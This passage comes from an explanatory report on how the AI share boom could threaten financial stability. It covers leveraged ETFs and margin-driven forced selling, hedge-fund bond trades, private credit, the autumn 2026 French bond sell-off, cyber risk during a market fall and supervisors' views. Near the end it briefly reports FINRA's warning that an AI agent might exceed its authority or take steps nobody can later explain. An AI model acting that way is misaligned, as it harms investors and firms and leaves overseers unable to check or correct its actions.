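American shares kept rising for about a month after Bailey's letter and peaked in early October. On 21 October the S&P 500 was up 13.3% for the year, by Yardeni's figures. The 5 November figures show a gain of only 7%, which suggests a fall of around 5% in two weeks, although the two figures come from different analysts.

Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November, and its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, took over temporarily. From 16 to 20 November, the companies in the technology-heavy Nasdaq composite lost more than $4 trillion in market value. Share prices had partly recovered by 26 November, Dow Jones reported.

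The fall was large but did not become the disorderly correction that Bailey feared. The Bank found that some hedge funds had made it worse by cutting their borrowing, with little effect on other markets. After the fall, the Bank still considered shares stretched on some measures and thought their prices depended heavily on technology companies earning the profits investors expected from AI, according to a Hong Kong news report, 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026).

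Investors also worried that AI would work well enough to ruin other companies. MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026) reported that Adobe's shares were down 38% for the year by early December, amid concern that AI tools would replace its design software.

### Is it a bubble?

In a bubble, investors pay prices that no plausible future profits could justify, usually because they expect to sell to someone else for more. The best argument that AI shares are not in a bubble is that profits have risen faster than prices. 24/7 Wall St. wrote that anyone who calls the market expensive "is working off stale math". Many dot-com companies had almost no revenue, whereas today's largest AI companies were very profitable before the boom and could fund its early years themselves. Demand for computing is so strong that people still use even older chips.

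A high CAPE is also a poor guide to timing. Leger (2026) argues in *Shiller CAPE Ratio* that it points to low long-run returns rather than an imminent crash. An investor who sold whenever the ratio looked high would have missed years of gains.

These are good arguments against comparing 2026 too closely with 2000, but the forward P/E is only as reliable as the profit forecasts behind it. Analysts expect S&P 500 profits of $427.70 per unit of the index in 2027. Over the past 25 years, their start-of-year forecasts have been 5.9% too high on average, MarketWatch reported. At the index's level of 3 November, an error of that size would only raise the ratio from 17.7 to just under 19. But if profits came in 30% below the forecast, the ratio would be about 25, roughly where it was in March 2000.

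An error that large is possible because the boom itself is lifting profits. Suppose a chip maker sells a cloud company $10 billion of chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports a $7 billion profit immediately, but the cloud company spreads the $10 billion cost over, say, five years, so its profit falls by only $2 billion in the first year. Their combined profit rises by $5 billion before anyone has used the chips. If the orders stop, the chip maker's profit disappears while the cloud company keeps deducting $2 billion a year. The profits are real and follow normal accounting rules, but investors would be wrong to treat all of them as permanent.

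The dispute therefore depends on how much outside customers will eventually pay for AI. The Bank of England listed several things that have to go right: companies must get enough chips and electricity, AI must become reliable and cheap enough for businesses to adopt widely, and investors must keep providing money until then. Fast technical progress makes adoption more likely but does not determine who will profit. If competition pushes prices down, AI could transform the economy while many of the companies that paid for the data centres earn poor returns, as railway investors did in nineteenth-century Britain.

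"Bubble" is probably too strong a word for the whole market at November's prices, since a large part of the profit is already being earned. It better describes companies that can pay their bills only by raising more money. Their debts were still small compared with the whole credit market at the start of 2026 but are growing fast.

Even a severe fall in share prices would not necessarily cause a financial crisis. In July the Bank's staff modelled a 45% drop in US shares over six quarters, caused by disappointment with AI, and a rise of 3.5 percentage points in the extra interest that companies pay over safe rates. In the model, British output fell by 2.2 percentage points. About half of that came from more expensive credit and a little over a third from lower share prices. British banks had already passed stress tests that covered damage on this scale. The Bank concluded that a fall in shares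 alone was unlikely to threaten UK financial stability directly, but that investors' borrowing could make the fall worse.

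## How leverage turns a fall in prices into forced selling

When prices fall, an investor who bought shares with borrowed money may have to sell near the bottom because the lender wants its money back, while one who owns shares outright can wait for prices to recover. In the August letter, Bailey named leveraged ETFs, momentum strategies and hedge funds, which all tend to sell after a fall, though for different reasons and at different speeds.

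### What a leveraged ETF has to sell

A leveraged ETF promises a multiple of each day's return, so it has to start every day with the same leverage. When prices fall, its holdings lose value but its debt doesn't shrink, so its leverage rises above the promised multiple and it has to sell.

Call the fund's own money E and its leverage L. It holds shares worth LE and owes (L − 1)E. If the price falls by a fraction r, the shares are worth LE(1 − r) and the fund's own money drops to E(1 − Lr). The fund can now hold only L times that smaller amount, or LE(1 − Lr). It must sell the difference:

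LE(1 − r) − LE(1 − Lr) = L(L − 1)rE

The table applies this to two funds that each start with $10 billion of their own money, after a 10% fall.

| | Two times leverage | Three times leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Shares held before the fall | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| Shares held after the fall | $18 billion | $27 billion |
| Own money after the fall | $8 billion | $7 billion |
| Shares it can keep | $16 billion | $21 billion |
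| Shares it must sell | $2 billion | $6 billion |

The sale triples between the two columns because L(L − 1) rises from 2 to 6.

Most of these funds sign derivatives contracts with banks and brokers instead of borrowing to buy shares directly. The banks and brokers often buy the shares themselves to cover what they owe the fund, as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) explained in its April 2026 stability report. When a fund cuts its contract, the bank or broker sells the shares, so the selling still reaches the market.

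Inverse ETFs, which gain when prices fall, also add to this selling. A fund that promises the opposite of the daily return has an L of −1, so L(L − 1) is 2, the same as for a fund with two times leverage. When prices fall, the fund makes money, so it has to increase its bet against the shares by selling more of them.

After a rise, the formula gives the amount the funds must buy. Buying after rises and selling after falls costs their investors money. In the IMF's example, a share falls by 20% one day and rises by 25% the next, which returns it to its starting price. A fund with two times leverage loses 40% and then gains 50%, and ends down 10%. These losses keep the funds from growing large unless investors keep adding money.

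### When one sale leads to another

Suppose that selling $1 billion of a share lowers its price by 1%. Bad news causes a 10% fall, and the $10 billion fund at two times leverage sells $2 billion, which lowers the price by another 2%. The fund has $8 billion of its own money left, so its next sale is 2 × 0.02 × $8 billion, or $320 million. That lowers the price by about 0.3%, and the next round is too small to notice. In total, the price falls by about 12% instead of 10%.

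In general, if each dollar of sales lowers the price by a fraction k, a fall of r causes a further fall of about kL(L − 1)E × r. The selling dies out if the multiplier, kL(L − 1)E, is less than one. It is 0.2 in the example, and would reach one if the fund were five times as large or if buyers became so scarce that $1 billion of sales moved the price by 5%. The second case is more worrying because buyers tend to disappear in a panic, when the funds have most to sell.

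Even if this number were above one, the price would not fall to zero. The fund shrinks as it loses money, and at some point investors who don't need to borrow will think the shares are cheap. Leveraged ETFs also rebalance once a day, near the close, so other investors have the night to decide whether to buy.

### Margin calls

A hedge fund's lender requires it to cover a minimum share of its holdings with its own money, known as margin. The fund doesn't have to keep its leverage at a fixed multiple, so it can get through a small fall in prices without selling. A slightly larger fall may take it below the minimum and force it to sell a lot at once.

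Suppose a hedge fund buys $100 million of shares with $20 million of its own money and $80 million borrowed from a bank. The bank requires 15% margin, meaning the fund's own money must make up at least 15% of the shares' value. If the shares fall 5%, the fund has $15 million of its own money in $95 million of shares, or 15.8%, which still meets the requirement. If they fall 10%, it has $10 million in $90 million of shares, or 11%, and the bank demands more cash, known as a margin call. If the fund has no spare cash, it can keep only $66.7 million of shares and must sell $23.3 million, more than a quarter of what it holds.

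The bank can force a sale even when the price hasn't moved. If it becomes nervous and raises the margin requirement from 15% to 25%, the same fund has to sell $20 million of its original $100 million. Lenders usually raise margins when prices are volatile, so these sales tend to add to the ones caused by falling prices.

The bank itself loses money if the price falls faster than the fund can sell. In this example, a sudden 25% fall would leave shares worth $75 million to cover an $80 million loan. In March 2021, banks lost more than $10 billion this way after financing Archegos, an American investment firm with huge leveraged bets on a few shares. Archegos could not meet its margin calls, and its banks rushed to sell the same shares. Credit Suisse alone lost about $5.5 billion, partly because other banks sold first.

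In its November report, the Bank of England warned that in a severe stress, selling by highly leveraged investors could pass losses or strain back to the banks that finance them. American banks are well placed to absorb some of this. The Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector*, part of its spring stability report, found that their capital was near historic highs and that leverage at broker-dealers, the firms that trade with and lend to hedge funds, was low. But it noted that broker-dealers limit their risk using measures that can rise sharply when markets become volatile. A broker-dealer near its limit may then cut its lending to every hedge fund, including those that have lost nothing.

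### Momentum and other rules

A momentum fund's own rule can make it sell after prices fall, much as if it were forced to. A fund might rank shares by their return over the past year, hold the top fifth and update the list monthly. If an AI share falls far enough, it drops off the list and the fund sells it. This selling is slower than a leveraged ETF's and does not require borrowed money. But because momentum funds tend to own the same shares, they also sell them at about the same time.

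Many hedge funds also bet against shares they expect to do badly. When such a fund has to cut its borrowing, it sells the shares it owns and buys back the ones it has bet against. In August 2007, funds that chose shares by computer did this at the same time and suffered severe losses within days, although the market as a whole barely moved. An index can therefore stay steady while investors rush to sell its most popular shares.

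Options can add to the selling. A dealer that has sold investors protection against a fall often has to sell shares as the price drops, to limit its own loss. The IMF reported that trading in equity options had reached almost 80% of the volume in shares, up about 60 percentage points in a decade. Options that expire the same day made up around 60% of trading in S&P 500 options. With these, dealers can switch within minutes from steadying prices to pushing them down.

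### How much borrowed money there is

Estimates of the money in leveraged ETFs in the summer of 2026 range from about $200 billion to $270 billion, depending on the date and which funds count:

- 金融界's *AI行情退潮重创投机产品 多只ETF大跌* (2026), a Chinese report from late June, gave a worldwide total of over $270 billion, with more than $200 billion of it in the United States and over $45 billion in Asia.
- Glow (2026), in *Friday Facts*, used data from LSEG Lipper, which put the worldwide total at $230 billion at the end of July.
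- S&P Global (2026) reported close to $200 billion on 31 July, and ETF Action's *Weekly Channel Summary* counted $199 billion in 693 leveraged and inverse funds.

In a reply to Bailey's letter, Glow doubted that demand for these funds was surging. They held only 1.04% of all the money in ETFs, and that share had stayed between 0.94% and 1.32% for three years. They took in $15.3 billion in the first seven months of 2026, less than 1% of what investors put into all ETFs. ETF Action found that investors had withdrawn a net $7.7 billion over the previous year from the funds it tracks.

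These are good reasons to doubt that small investors were suddenly rushing into leverage, but leveraged funds' share of all ETFs is the wrong measure of the danger. Most ETFs never have to sell because prices fall, so their growth does nothing to offset the leveraged funds' selling. The danger depends on how much of each stock leveraged funds hold compared with its trading volume.

By that standard the funds have become riskier. A Bloomberg News analysis of about 800 of them, reported in 华尔街见闻's *杠杆资金正在绑架AI行情?* (2026), found that AI-related shares had grown from 26% of their exposure in 2022 to 58% by mid-2026. Ten companies accounted for two-thirds of that AI exposure. Leveraged single-share funds were even more concentrated, with nearly half of their exposure in four memory-chip makers (SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron and SanDisk). Funds tied to the main memory-chip companies had taken in more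 than $19 billion since mid-2025. A summary from ETF Action, which appears to cover only American funds, counted 440 single-share ETFs with $32 billion.

Investors also borrow directly from their brokers. In the United States, this margin debt passed $1 trillion for the first time in June 2025, or less than 2% of the value of American shares. In South Korea, where small investors are especially keen on chip shares, margin lending had doubled by July 2026, according to Market Matters, an Australian investment newsletter. The newsletter also reported that more than 30% of the equity ETFs launched in 2026 were leveraged.

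Hedge funds are much larger, with assets that the Federal Reserve put at $13.7 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, up almost 15% in a year. Their leverage was near its record. According to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, the Fed's November 2026 report found leverage at its highest since the data began in 2013 and concentrated in a small number of funds. The IMF calculated that the ten largest funds held over a third of the industry's total positions, up from a fifth a decade earlier. But these figures combine shares with government bonds and interest-rate contracts, where hedge funds use the most leverage, so it is hard to tell from them how many shares the funds would have to sell.

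### Set against a day's trading

The Japanese bank Nomura estimated that when leveraged ETFs were at their largest, in June, each 1% move in the securities they tracked made them buy or sell about $10 billion, 华尔街见闻 reported. The formula gives a range that includes this estimate. With $270 billion of their own money, the funds would trade $5.4 billion per 1% move if all had two times leverage, and $16.2 billion if all had three times.

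At Nomura's rate, a 5% fall would lead to about $50 billion of sales. Roughly $1 trillion of American shares change hands on a typical day, so the sales would be about 5% of the day's trading, even if they were all in the United States. But the funds have to trade close to the end of the day, and the closing auctions, in which exchanges set the official final prices, handle only about a tenth of daily trading. The sales would equal about half of that, although banks can spread some of them over the afternoon.

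The problem is worse when a fund tracks a single company. A Hong Kong fund that promises twice the daily return of SK Hynix grew to almost $17 billion at its peak. At that size, a 10% fall in the share price would force it to sell $3.4 billion of SK Hynix shares, and investors warned that the fund had become too big relative to normal trading in them. At one point, leveraged ETFs on SK Hynix and Samsung accounted for 70% of a day's trading on the Seoul market. Most of that was probably investors trading the funds with each other, which doesn't require anyone to sell the underlying shares, so the 70% figure exaggerates the funds' effect on prices.

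### Earlier episodes

On 5 February 2018 the S&P 500 fell by 4.1%, a large but not extraordinary drop. The VIX, an index of how volatile investors expect shares to be, more than doubled. Several funds had bet on calm markets by promising investors the opposite of the daily return on VIX futures, which meant they had to buy futures when prices rose. If futures rise by 50%, a $1 billion fund of this kind loses $500 million and has to buy $1 billion of futures, twice what it has left. The funds' buying drove futures higher late in the day, and one of the largest funds lost over 90% of its value and closed. The damage was mostly confined to those funds, and the S&P 500 regained its January peak that August.

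The fall of 5 August 2024 was broader. Investors had borrowed cheaply in yen to buy assets elsewhere, and a rising yen made those loans more expensive to repay. Japan's Nikkei index lost 12.4% in a day and regained most of it the next. FX Markets' *BIS says carry trade unwind is part of broader pattern* reported that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, considered the repayment of yen loans only one part of a wider reduction in borrowing. Hedge funds that run many strategies spread the losses between markets, because a fund that loses money on one trade may sell unrelated assets to raise cash.

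A more recent case is a boom and bust in silver and gold. In March 2026 the BIS (2026) examined the part that leveraged small investors had played in it. According to the blog post *Five WTF moments from BIS quarterly* (2026), the share of the silver futures market that leveraged ETFs would have to sell on a bad day had doubled during 2025. When the price fell, the funds sold automatically. Exchanges also raised margin requirements during the crash, which forced other investors to sell.

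### AI shares in 2026

South Korea's KOSPI index, which is heavily weighted toward chip makers, fell 12% in one day early in the Middle East conflict. The IMF cited press reports that leveraged ETFs contributed to the fall. But the war was itself an obvious reason to sell, and nobody has shown how much smaller the fall would have been without them.

On 5 June the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, fell by 5.2%. A note that promised three times the daily return of big technology shares lost 16% (Williams, 2026, *$10,000 in FNGU Became $8,392 in One Session*). At Nomura's rate, leveraged funds would have sold about $50 billion that day. On 24 June the Nasdaq 100 was about 3% above its 5 June close, which suggests that the selling did not feed on itself.

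It was then having another bad week, losing more than 4%, while several popular Korean leveraged funds lost over 20%. Leveraged funds tied to SpaceX, which had attracted nearly $1 billion since their launch that month, were down about 40%. Television commentators debated whether such funds had begun to drive prices more than companies' prospects did (Liverance, 2026, *Are Leveraged SpaceX ETFs The Root Cause of the Stock Market's Tech Sell-Off?*). Barclays thought the funds' automatic trades, by then several times their long-run average in the United States, were large enough to noticeably move shares and indices. This claim is weaker than saying the funds caused the fall, but more plausible, because they only react to a move that something else has started.

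The Bank of England reported in November that weaknesses it had already identified had amplified some market moves since July, though little of this had spread from one market to another. For example, it had indications that hedge funds had helped push up French government bond yields by cutting their borrowing. Forced selling has probably made some daily falls in AI shares larger, but it has not prolonged them. All these falls ended when investors with spare money decided to buy. They would have less reason to buy if the bad news were lasting, for example if AI companies' customers stopped paying.

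### Why studies disagree

Economists were already arguing about leveraged ETFs when the funds were much smaller than they are now. In *Are Leveraged and Inverse ETFs the New Portfolio Insurers?* (2013), Tugkan Tuzun of the Federal Reserve found that the funds' rebalancing moved share prices and added to volatility. He compared it to the automatic selling programmes that many people blame for the crash of October 1987. A year later, Ivan Ivanov and Stephen Lenkey concluded in *Are Concerns About Leveraged ETFs Overblown?* that such concerns were largely exaggerated.

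Their main reason was that investors move money in and out of the funds, which the formula leaves out. After a 10% fall, the $10 billion fund at two times leverage has $8 billion of its own money and $18 billion of shares. If investors see a bargain and add $1 billion, the fund has $9 billion of its own money, its leverage is back to two, and it sells nothing. If they get scared and withdraw $1 billion, it has to sell $4 billion of shares instead of $2 billion.

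Ivanov and Lenkey found that money moving into and out of leveraged funds considerably reduced the funds' need to rebalance. The IMF instead assumes that investors add money after gains and withdraw it after losses, but it cites a 1998 study of ordinary mutual funds. Ivanov and Lenkey's evidence is more direct, but it is more than a decade old and is of little help in predicting whether a Korean investor with a leveraged SK Hynix fund will buy more in a crash.

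The results also depend on which days researchers examine. The IMF studied leveraged funds on 14 companies listed in the United States, including Nvidia and Tesla, from 2020 to 2025. Shares in which the funds had larger positions were more volatile within the day, but that could be because the funds trade more when prices move a lot. After adjusting for market-wide movements and each share's usual sensitivity to them, the IMF found that larger fund positions were associated with higher volatility mainly on the most turbulent 10% of days. According to a 2022 study by Barbon and others that the IMF cites, the funds may even steady prices on other days, because traders expect their orders and prepare to take the other side.

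An average over several years can therefore make the effect look small even if it is large on the few days that matter for financial stability. The IMF's sample also ends before the 2026 boom in memory-chip funds and includes none of the four chip makers that now dominate single-share funds. The IMF's finding for calm days depends on traders having time to prepare. Rocky Fishman, founder of Asym Research, told Bloomberg that he worried most about major news breaking just before the close, when the funds would have to finish their trades within minutes.

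## What happens if several shocks come together

Bailey was more worried about several markets getting into trouble at once than about any one of them. After its members met in London on 1 June, the FSB (2026) similarly reported their "particular concern" that a combination of shocks could trigger several financial vulnerabilities at the same time.

Suppose government bonds and private credit each have a 10% chance of serious trouble in any year. If the two risks are unrelated, the chance of both in the same year is 1%. If trouble in one makes trouble in the other 50% likely, the chance of both rises to 5%. Each market's own risk is still 10%, so a supervisor who watched them separately would not notice the change.

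### Government debt

When shares fall, investors usually buy government bonds because they expect governments to repay them. This raises bond prices and offsets some of the investors' losses. The weaknesses in sovereign debt that Bailey listed make this protection less reliable.

A bond pays fixed sums, so its price falls when investors demand a higher yield. A government pays the higher yield only when it borrows, so the effect depends on how much of its debt matures soon. If a government owes €1 trillion and has to replace a tenth of it this year, a rise of one percentage point in yields adds €1 billion to its annual interest. If it has to replace a third, the rise adds €3.3 billion. Heavy new borrowing adds further interest, and investors who start to doubt that the government can pay may demand a still higher yield.

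Governments also depend more on hedge funds to buy their bonds. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, described these buyers as "price-sensitive, leveraged, international" in an October interview, according to HedgeCo's *Bank of England’s Breeden Warned Hedge Funds’ Growing Bond-Market Role Raises Spillover Risk* (2026). Hedge funds held a record 7% of the US government bond market, about $2 trillion, at the end of 2025.

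Many of these hedge funds use the basis trade. A fund buys a government bond, sells a futures contract on the same bond at a slightly higher price, and keeps the difference. Because the difference is tiny, the fund borrows heavily, usually through repo, a short-term loan secured on the bonds. The ECB put the leverage in these trades at roughly 25 times, according to Hedgeweek's *ECB flags hedge fund leverage as potential threat to European bond market*.

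At that leverage, a fund with $100 million of its own money holds $2.5 billion of bonds, which is a margin of 4%. If its lenders raise the margin to 5%, the fund can hold only $2 billion and has to sell $500 million of bonds.

Hedge funds' leveraged positions in the repo market for gilts (British government bonds) reached a record of nearly £100 billion in November 2025. The Financial Express' *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending* reported that a few funds, mostly American-managed, accounted for most of this and had to renew their loans very often. In normal times, these funds help governments by buying bonds that others do not want and making trading easier, so driving them out would probably make government borrowing more expensive.

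### Private credit

Private credit has a different problem, because its loans have few buyers. A fund estimates what its loans are worth, and the estimate can lag behind bad news. Suppose a fund values its loans at $1 billion when they are really worth $900 million, and investors with $200 million in the fund withdraw at the stated value. The remaining investors have claims of $800 million on loans worth $700 million, so they lose 12.5% instead of 10%. Investors who suspect that the loans are overvalued therefore have a reason to withdraw early.

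Funds can limit withdrawals, and many do not allow them at all until the loans mature. This protects funds from having to sell loans cheaply. But investors who need money and cannot get it from a fund may sell other assets, such as government bonds.

Banks lend to the funds and often to the same companies. The funds' investors take the first losses, which gives the banks some protection. The ECB believes that banks with little direct exposure to AI could still face losses through their strong links with non-banks. Private credit borrowers also tend to pay floating rates, so a rise in interest rates soon raises their interest payments.

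Two American bankruptcies in September 2025 showed how little lenders may know about their borrowers. First Brands, which made car parts, and Tricolor, which lent to car buyers with poor credit, both failed amid accusations that they had pledged the same assets to more than one lender. Both companies had borrowed from banks as well as funds, so their failures are not evidence against private credit alone. That December the Bank of England listed high leverage, weak lending standards and opacity among the problems in risky credit markets. The FSB's members noted in June that parts of the private credit sector had never been through a long downturn.

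### An energy shock that reaches every market

The war in the Middle East is the best current example of one shock putting pressure on many markets. It raised energy prices, which raised inflation. Central banks then raised interest rates or prepared to, and bond yields went up. Governments, private credit borrowers and companies building data centres had to pay more to borrow, while households had less to spend.

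The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) describes a "substantial negative supply shock" that was likely to interact with weaknesses in government debt, share prices and private credit. A memorandum between the United States and Iran had eased the pressure by July, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026), but energy prices then rose again, and inflation in the euro area reached 3.8% in September.

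The ECB found in November that optimism about AI was partly offsetting the effect of the energy shock on markets and growth. If that optimism faded while energy was still expensive, investors would face the loss of optimism and the full effect of the energy shock at the same time.

### French bonds in the autumn

In June the French government could borrow for ten years at 3.75%. The Banque de France (2026) reported that this was 0.4 percentage points more than before the war, but the gap between French and German yields had widened by only 0.08 points. That gap is the extra interest investors want for lending to France instead of Germany, the euro area's safest large borrower.

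The gap between French and German bond yields was 0.92 percentage points when the ECB met in September, according to EconoTimes' *French Bond Premium Over Germany Reaches 167 Basis Points Before ECB Decision* (2026). Investors sold French bonds heavily on 1 October after France's fiscal watchdog called the government's budget plans too optimistic, and the gap reached 1.54 points the next day. Street protests, the difficulty of passing a budget and the approach of the 2027 presidential election kept pressure on French bonds.

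BNN Bloomberg's *French debt risk premium reaches euro zone sovereign crisis levels* (2026) reported that on 22 October the gap widened to 1.74 percentage points, the most since November 2011, and the French ten-year yield rose as high as 5.14%. A ten-year bond sold at a yield of 3.75% loses about 11% of its price when its yield rises to 5.14%.

Hedge funds made the fall worse. Taula Capital Management, Balyasny Asset Management and others had bet on the gap between French yields and interest-rate swaps, contracts that exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones. Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund trade unwinds amplify French bond market rout*, citing people who spoke to Bloomberg, reports that the funds rushed to exit these trades as their losses grew. Marion Le Morhedec, who oversees bond investments at Fidelity International, thought hedge funds could account for around half of the recent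 moves in the gap. The Bank of England also concluded from its conversations with traders that hedge funds had contributed, but it did not say by how much.

The selling did not trigger more selling, probably mainly because the repo market stayed stable. Hedgeweek's *French repo market remains stable despite hedge fund bond sell-off* reported that French repo rates in mid-October were only slightly above their three-month average. Funds could still renew their loans, so those that sold were mostly cutting their losses or their risk. A shortage of repo loans would have forced the remaining funds to sell too, pushing prices down and making lenders more nervous. Further cuts to France's credit rating could have caused such a shortage, because some lenders cannot accept bonds with low ratings as security.

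By 2 December, the French yield had fallen back to 4.59% and the gap to 1.27 points, according to *Le taux d'emprunt français recule, les marchés regardent 2027 de plus près* (Montor, 2026). Investors had become less worried about who would win the presidency, but the gap was still wider than in September.

British bonds fell in the same weeks, and 30-year yields passed 6%, according to Euronews' *Bond rout pauses after French and UK yields hit decades-long highs* (2026). The Bank of England put the rise in yields down mainly to energy prices and resilient growth, which led investors to expect higher interest rates. It found little spillover from France, and trading in gilts stayed normal.

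### From AI profits to government bonds

Investors could also start selling government bonds because of losses on AI. The table follows that scenario one link at a time.

| Link | Observed | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies earn less than expected and their shares fall | Sharp falls in AI shares, including one in November that partly reversed | A lasting fall caused by weak profits |
| AI borrowers struggle to repay | Weaker AI companies already pay much more to borrow | Defaults at many of them together |
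| Private credit funds lose money and investors try to leave | A rise in withdrawal requests in spring 2026, which some funds limited | AI loans as the cause |
| Investors short of cash sell government bonds | March 2020, after a different shock | The same response to losses on AI |
| Banks and other lenders cut credit to healthy borrowers | The 2008 crisis | A repeat now that banks have more capital |

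The fourth link is the most doubtful. An AI slump would slow the economy, and central banks might respond by cutting interest rates, which would raise the price of government bonds. The Bank of England also thinks the AI boom's demand for money may be pushing up global interest rates. If so, the end of the boom would push them down. Most investors would therefore have good reasons to buy government bonds.

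But some investors would have to sell whatever they could. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors who needed cash sold even US government bonds, and the ten-year yield rose by more than half a percentage point in nine days. The Federal Reserve bought about $1 trillion of bonds within weeks to restore order. In November, according to Dow Jones, the Bank of England warned that international investors who lost money on shares in a shock worse than this autumn's might also cut their leverage elsewhere, including in government bonds.

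In an exercise it completed in 2024, the Bank asked banks, insurers, pension funds and hedge funds how they would react to a severe market shock. Pension and other fund managers planned to sell corporate bonds before government bonds, according to MNI's *Geopolitical Threats See Greater Risks To Outlook*. The Bank warned that trading in sterling corporate bonds could suddenly dry up as a result. Companies would then struggle to borrow long before the government did.

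Central banks can also break the fourth link by buying bonds. The Bank of England did so in autumn 2022, when British pension funds had to sell gilts. Inflation was around 10% at the time, so high inflation does not rule out a rescue, although it makes one more awkward. The Bank kept its purchases temporary and sold the bonds within months.

### A cyberattack on a falling market

Suppose that shares fall 8% on a Tuesday and that attackers shut down a major payment system on Wednesday morning, before traders have paid their margin calls. Even a trader with plenty of money cannot pay. The clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees their trades, must either declare the trader in default and sell the trader's positions into a falling market, or wait and bear the risk that the trader really is broke.

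Lenders cannot tell a borrower that is unable to pay from one whose payment is stuck, so they may stop lending to both. Firms short of money then sell assets in whichever markets are still open.

Parts of this have happened. The ransomware attack on ICBC Financial Services in November 2023 left the firm temporarily owing BNY Mellon $9 billion, far more than its capital, and its Chinese parent had to send it money. In November 2025 a cooling failure at a data centre stopped trading on the American futures exchange CME for about ten hours. It was the day after Thanksgiving, when few people were trading. On a day of heavy selling, a hedge fund with a basis trade could have sold its bonds but been unable to close the futures contracts that went with them.

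The closest precedent for both shocks together is September 2001. The attacks on New York damaged offices and communications that the financial system relied on, when the American economy was in recession and technology shares had been falling for over a year. The Bank of New York had trouble processing payments and bond trades, and other banks ran short of money. The Federal Reserve lent around $45 billion directly to banks on 12 September, compared with almost nothing on a normal day.

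The stock exchanges stayed closed for the rest of the week after the September 11 attacks. The S&P 500 fell 4.9% on the day they reopened, but returned to its earlier level about a month after the attacks. The closure gave people time to repair their systems and prevented some panic selling. This precedent is reassuring, but one large difference is that in 2001 everyone could see what had happened and nobody suspected that the surviving records were false.

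An attack that altered records during a market fall is still hypothetical, as is one that shut down the central bank's own payment system. Losing that system would make it much harder to deliver emergency loans like those of 2001.

### Testing both at once

Testing for shocks separately can miss the danger of several happening together. For example, a firm with £2 billion in cash would pass a market test in which it has to meet £1.5 billion of margin calls. It would also pass a cyber test in which £1 billion it was expecting arrives late. If both happened on the same day, it would need £2.5 billion and run out of money.

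The Bank of England's 2024 exercise covered a market shock, while its 2026 cyber exercise starts with the failure of a cloud company. In December 2025, the Bank also began an exercise on private markets to study how private credit funds, private equity firms and their banks would behave in a severe global downturn. It expected to publish the final results in early 2027.

Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Lee have modelled something closer to several shocks coming together in work for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They used records of payments between American banks and assumed that an attack stopped one large bank from sending payments for a day, though it could still receive them. They counted other banks as impaired if this left them unusually short of reserves. An attack on any of the five most active banks affected 38% of the network on average.

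A 2022 follow-up paper repeated the exercise for calm and stressed periods. The same attack did more harm when markets were under strain. At the start of the pandemic, the potential damage was about 50% greater than in the rest of 2020, because banks were making larger payments and more of the money was passing through a few of them.

This is direct evidence that a cyberattack would be worse during a market fall. But the model covers only payments between banks. It leaves out the forced sales of shares and bonds that a payment failure might cause, which probably makes the harm look smaller than it would be. Its basic version also assumes that banks keep paying as usual, which makes the result look milder, and that the central bank does not step in, which makes it look worse.

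### The Bank of England's judgement in November

The autumn of 2026 was a partial test of Bailey's concern. Energy prices rose, French bonds fell and investors repeatedly changed their minds about AI. Several of these shocks hit some hedge funds at once. Hedgeweek attributed their difficult September to rising yields, higher oil prices and swings in AI shares.

In an assessment published on 26 November, the Bank of England found some amplification within markets but concluded that "spillovers across markets have been limited and the UK financial system has been resilient". Hedge funds had slightly reduced their net repo borrowing since July, but their leverage was still high by historical standards.

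The Bank nevertheless concluded that the risk of several vulnerabilities striking together had increased, mainly because the spread of AI financing was tying markets more closely together, higher interest rates had left governments and some households less able to cope, and cyber and operational risks had become a more prominent threat to financial stability.

These findings are compatible, because a system can withstand one period of shocks and still be more exposed to the next, but they deserve different weight. The Bank observed the limited spillovers, while the greater risk of a joint failure is a judgement about events that have not happened. Bailey also chairs the FPC, whose views the report sets out, so the report's agreement with his August letter is not independent support. The finding that spillovers were limited is more persuasive because it does not help his case.

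The test was also milder than the scenarios above. AI shares partly recovered within days, repo lenders kept lending, and the payment failure at JPMorgan Chase in November was short. Bailey was concerned about what would happen if shares did not recover, repo lenders stopped lending and a payment failure lasted longer, all in the same week.

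## What FINRA, Canada's OSFI and other supervisors said

Bailey leads both the FSB and the Bank of England committee whose November report supported his view, so other supervisors' statements are a better check on his warning. On the day the FSB released his letter, InvestmentNews reported that the FSB, FINRA in the United States and OSFI in Canada had each called AI a threat to financial stability because of stretched valuations, borrowing by small investors and weak cyber defences. That summarises Bailey's letter fairly, but it only partly describes OSFI's position and barely describes FINRA's.

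### FINRA and the brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a non-profit organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. It writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US government's markets regulator, oversees its work. FINRA has no power over banks, insurers, most hedge funds or the companies that build AI models.

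InvestmentNews relied on FINRA's 2026 oversight report, a yearly guide to its inspectors' findings, and dated it to January 2026. FINRA's *Cybersecurity* page, which lists its alerts and guidance, dates chapters of that report to 9 December 2025. Anthropic announced Mythos four months later, so FINRA was not writing about the models that alarmed Bailey.

*GenAI*, the AI chapter of FINRA's report, is about brokers' own use of AI, most often to summarise documents. A model might invent a fact or misread a rule, and an employee might act on the mistake. An AI agent might exceed its authority or take so many steps that nobody can work out afterwards why it acted. FINRA warned that agents could harm "investors, firms or the markets", but it did not explain how they could harm the markets, and the chapter does not discuss share valuations or leverage. The chapter imposes no new duties. FINRA's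 existing rules apply to any technology, and firms "may want to consider" steps such as testing their models and logging employees' prompts.

The chapter on suppliers is closer to Bailey's concerns. FINRA had received more reports of cyberattacks and outages at brokers' suppliers, and it noted that a single attack or outage could affect many of its members. It did not discuss missed payments or a loss of confidence, which would turn a shared outage into a threat to financial stability.

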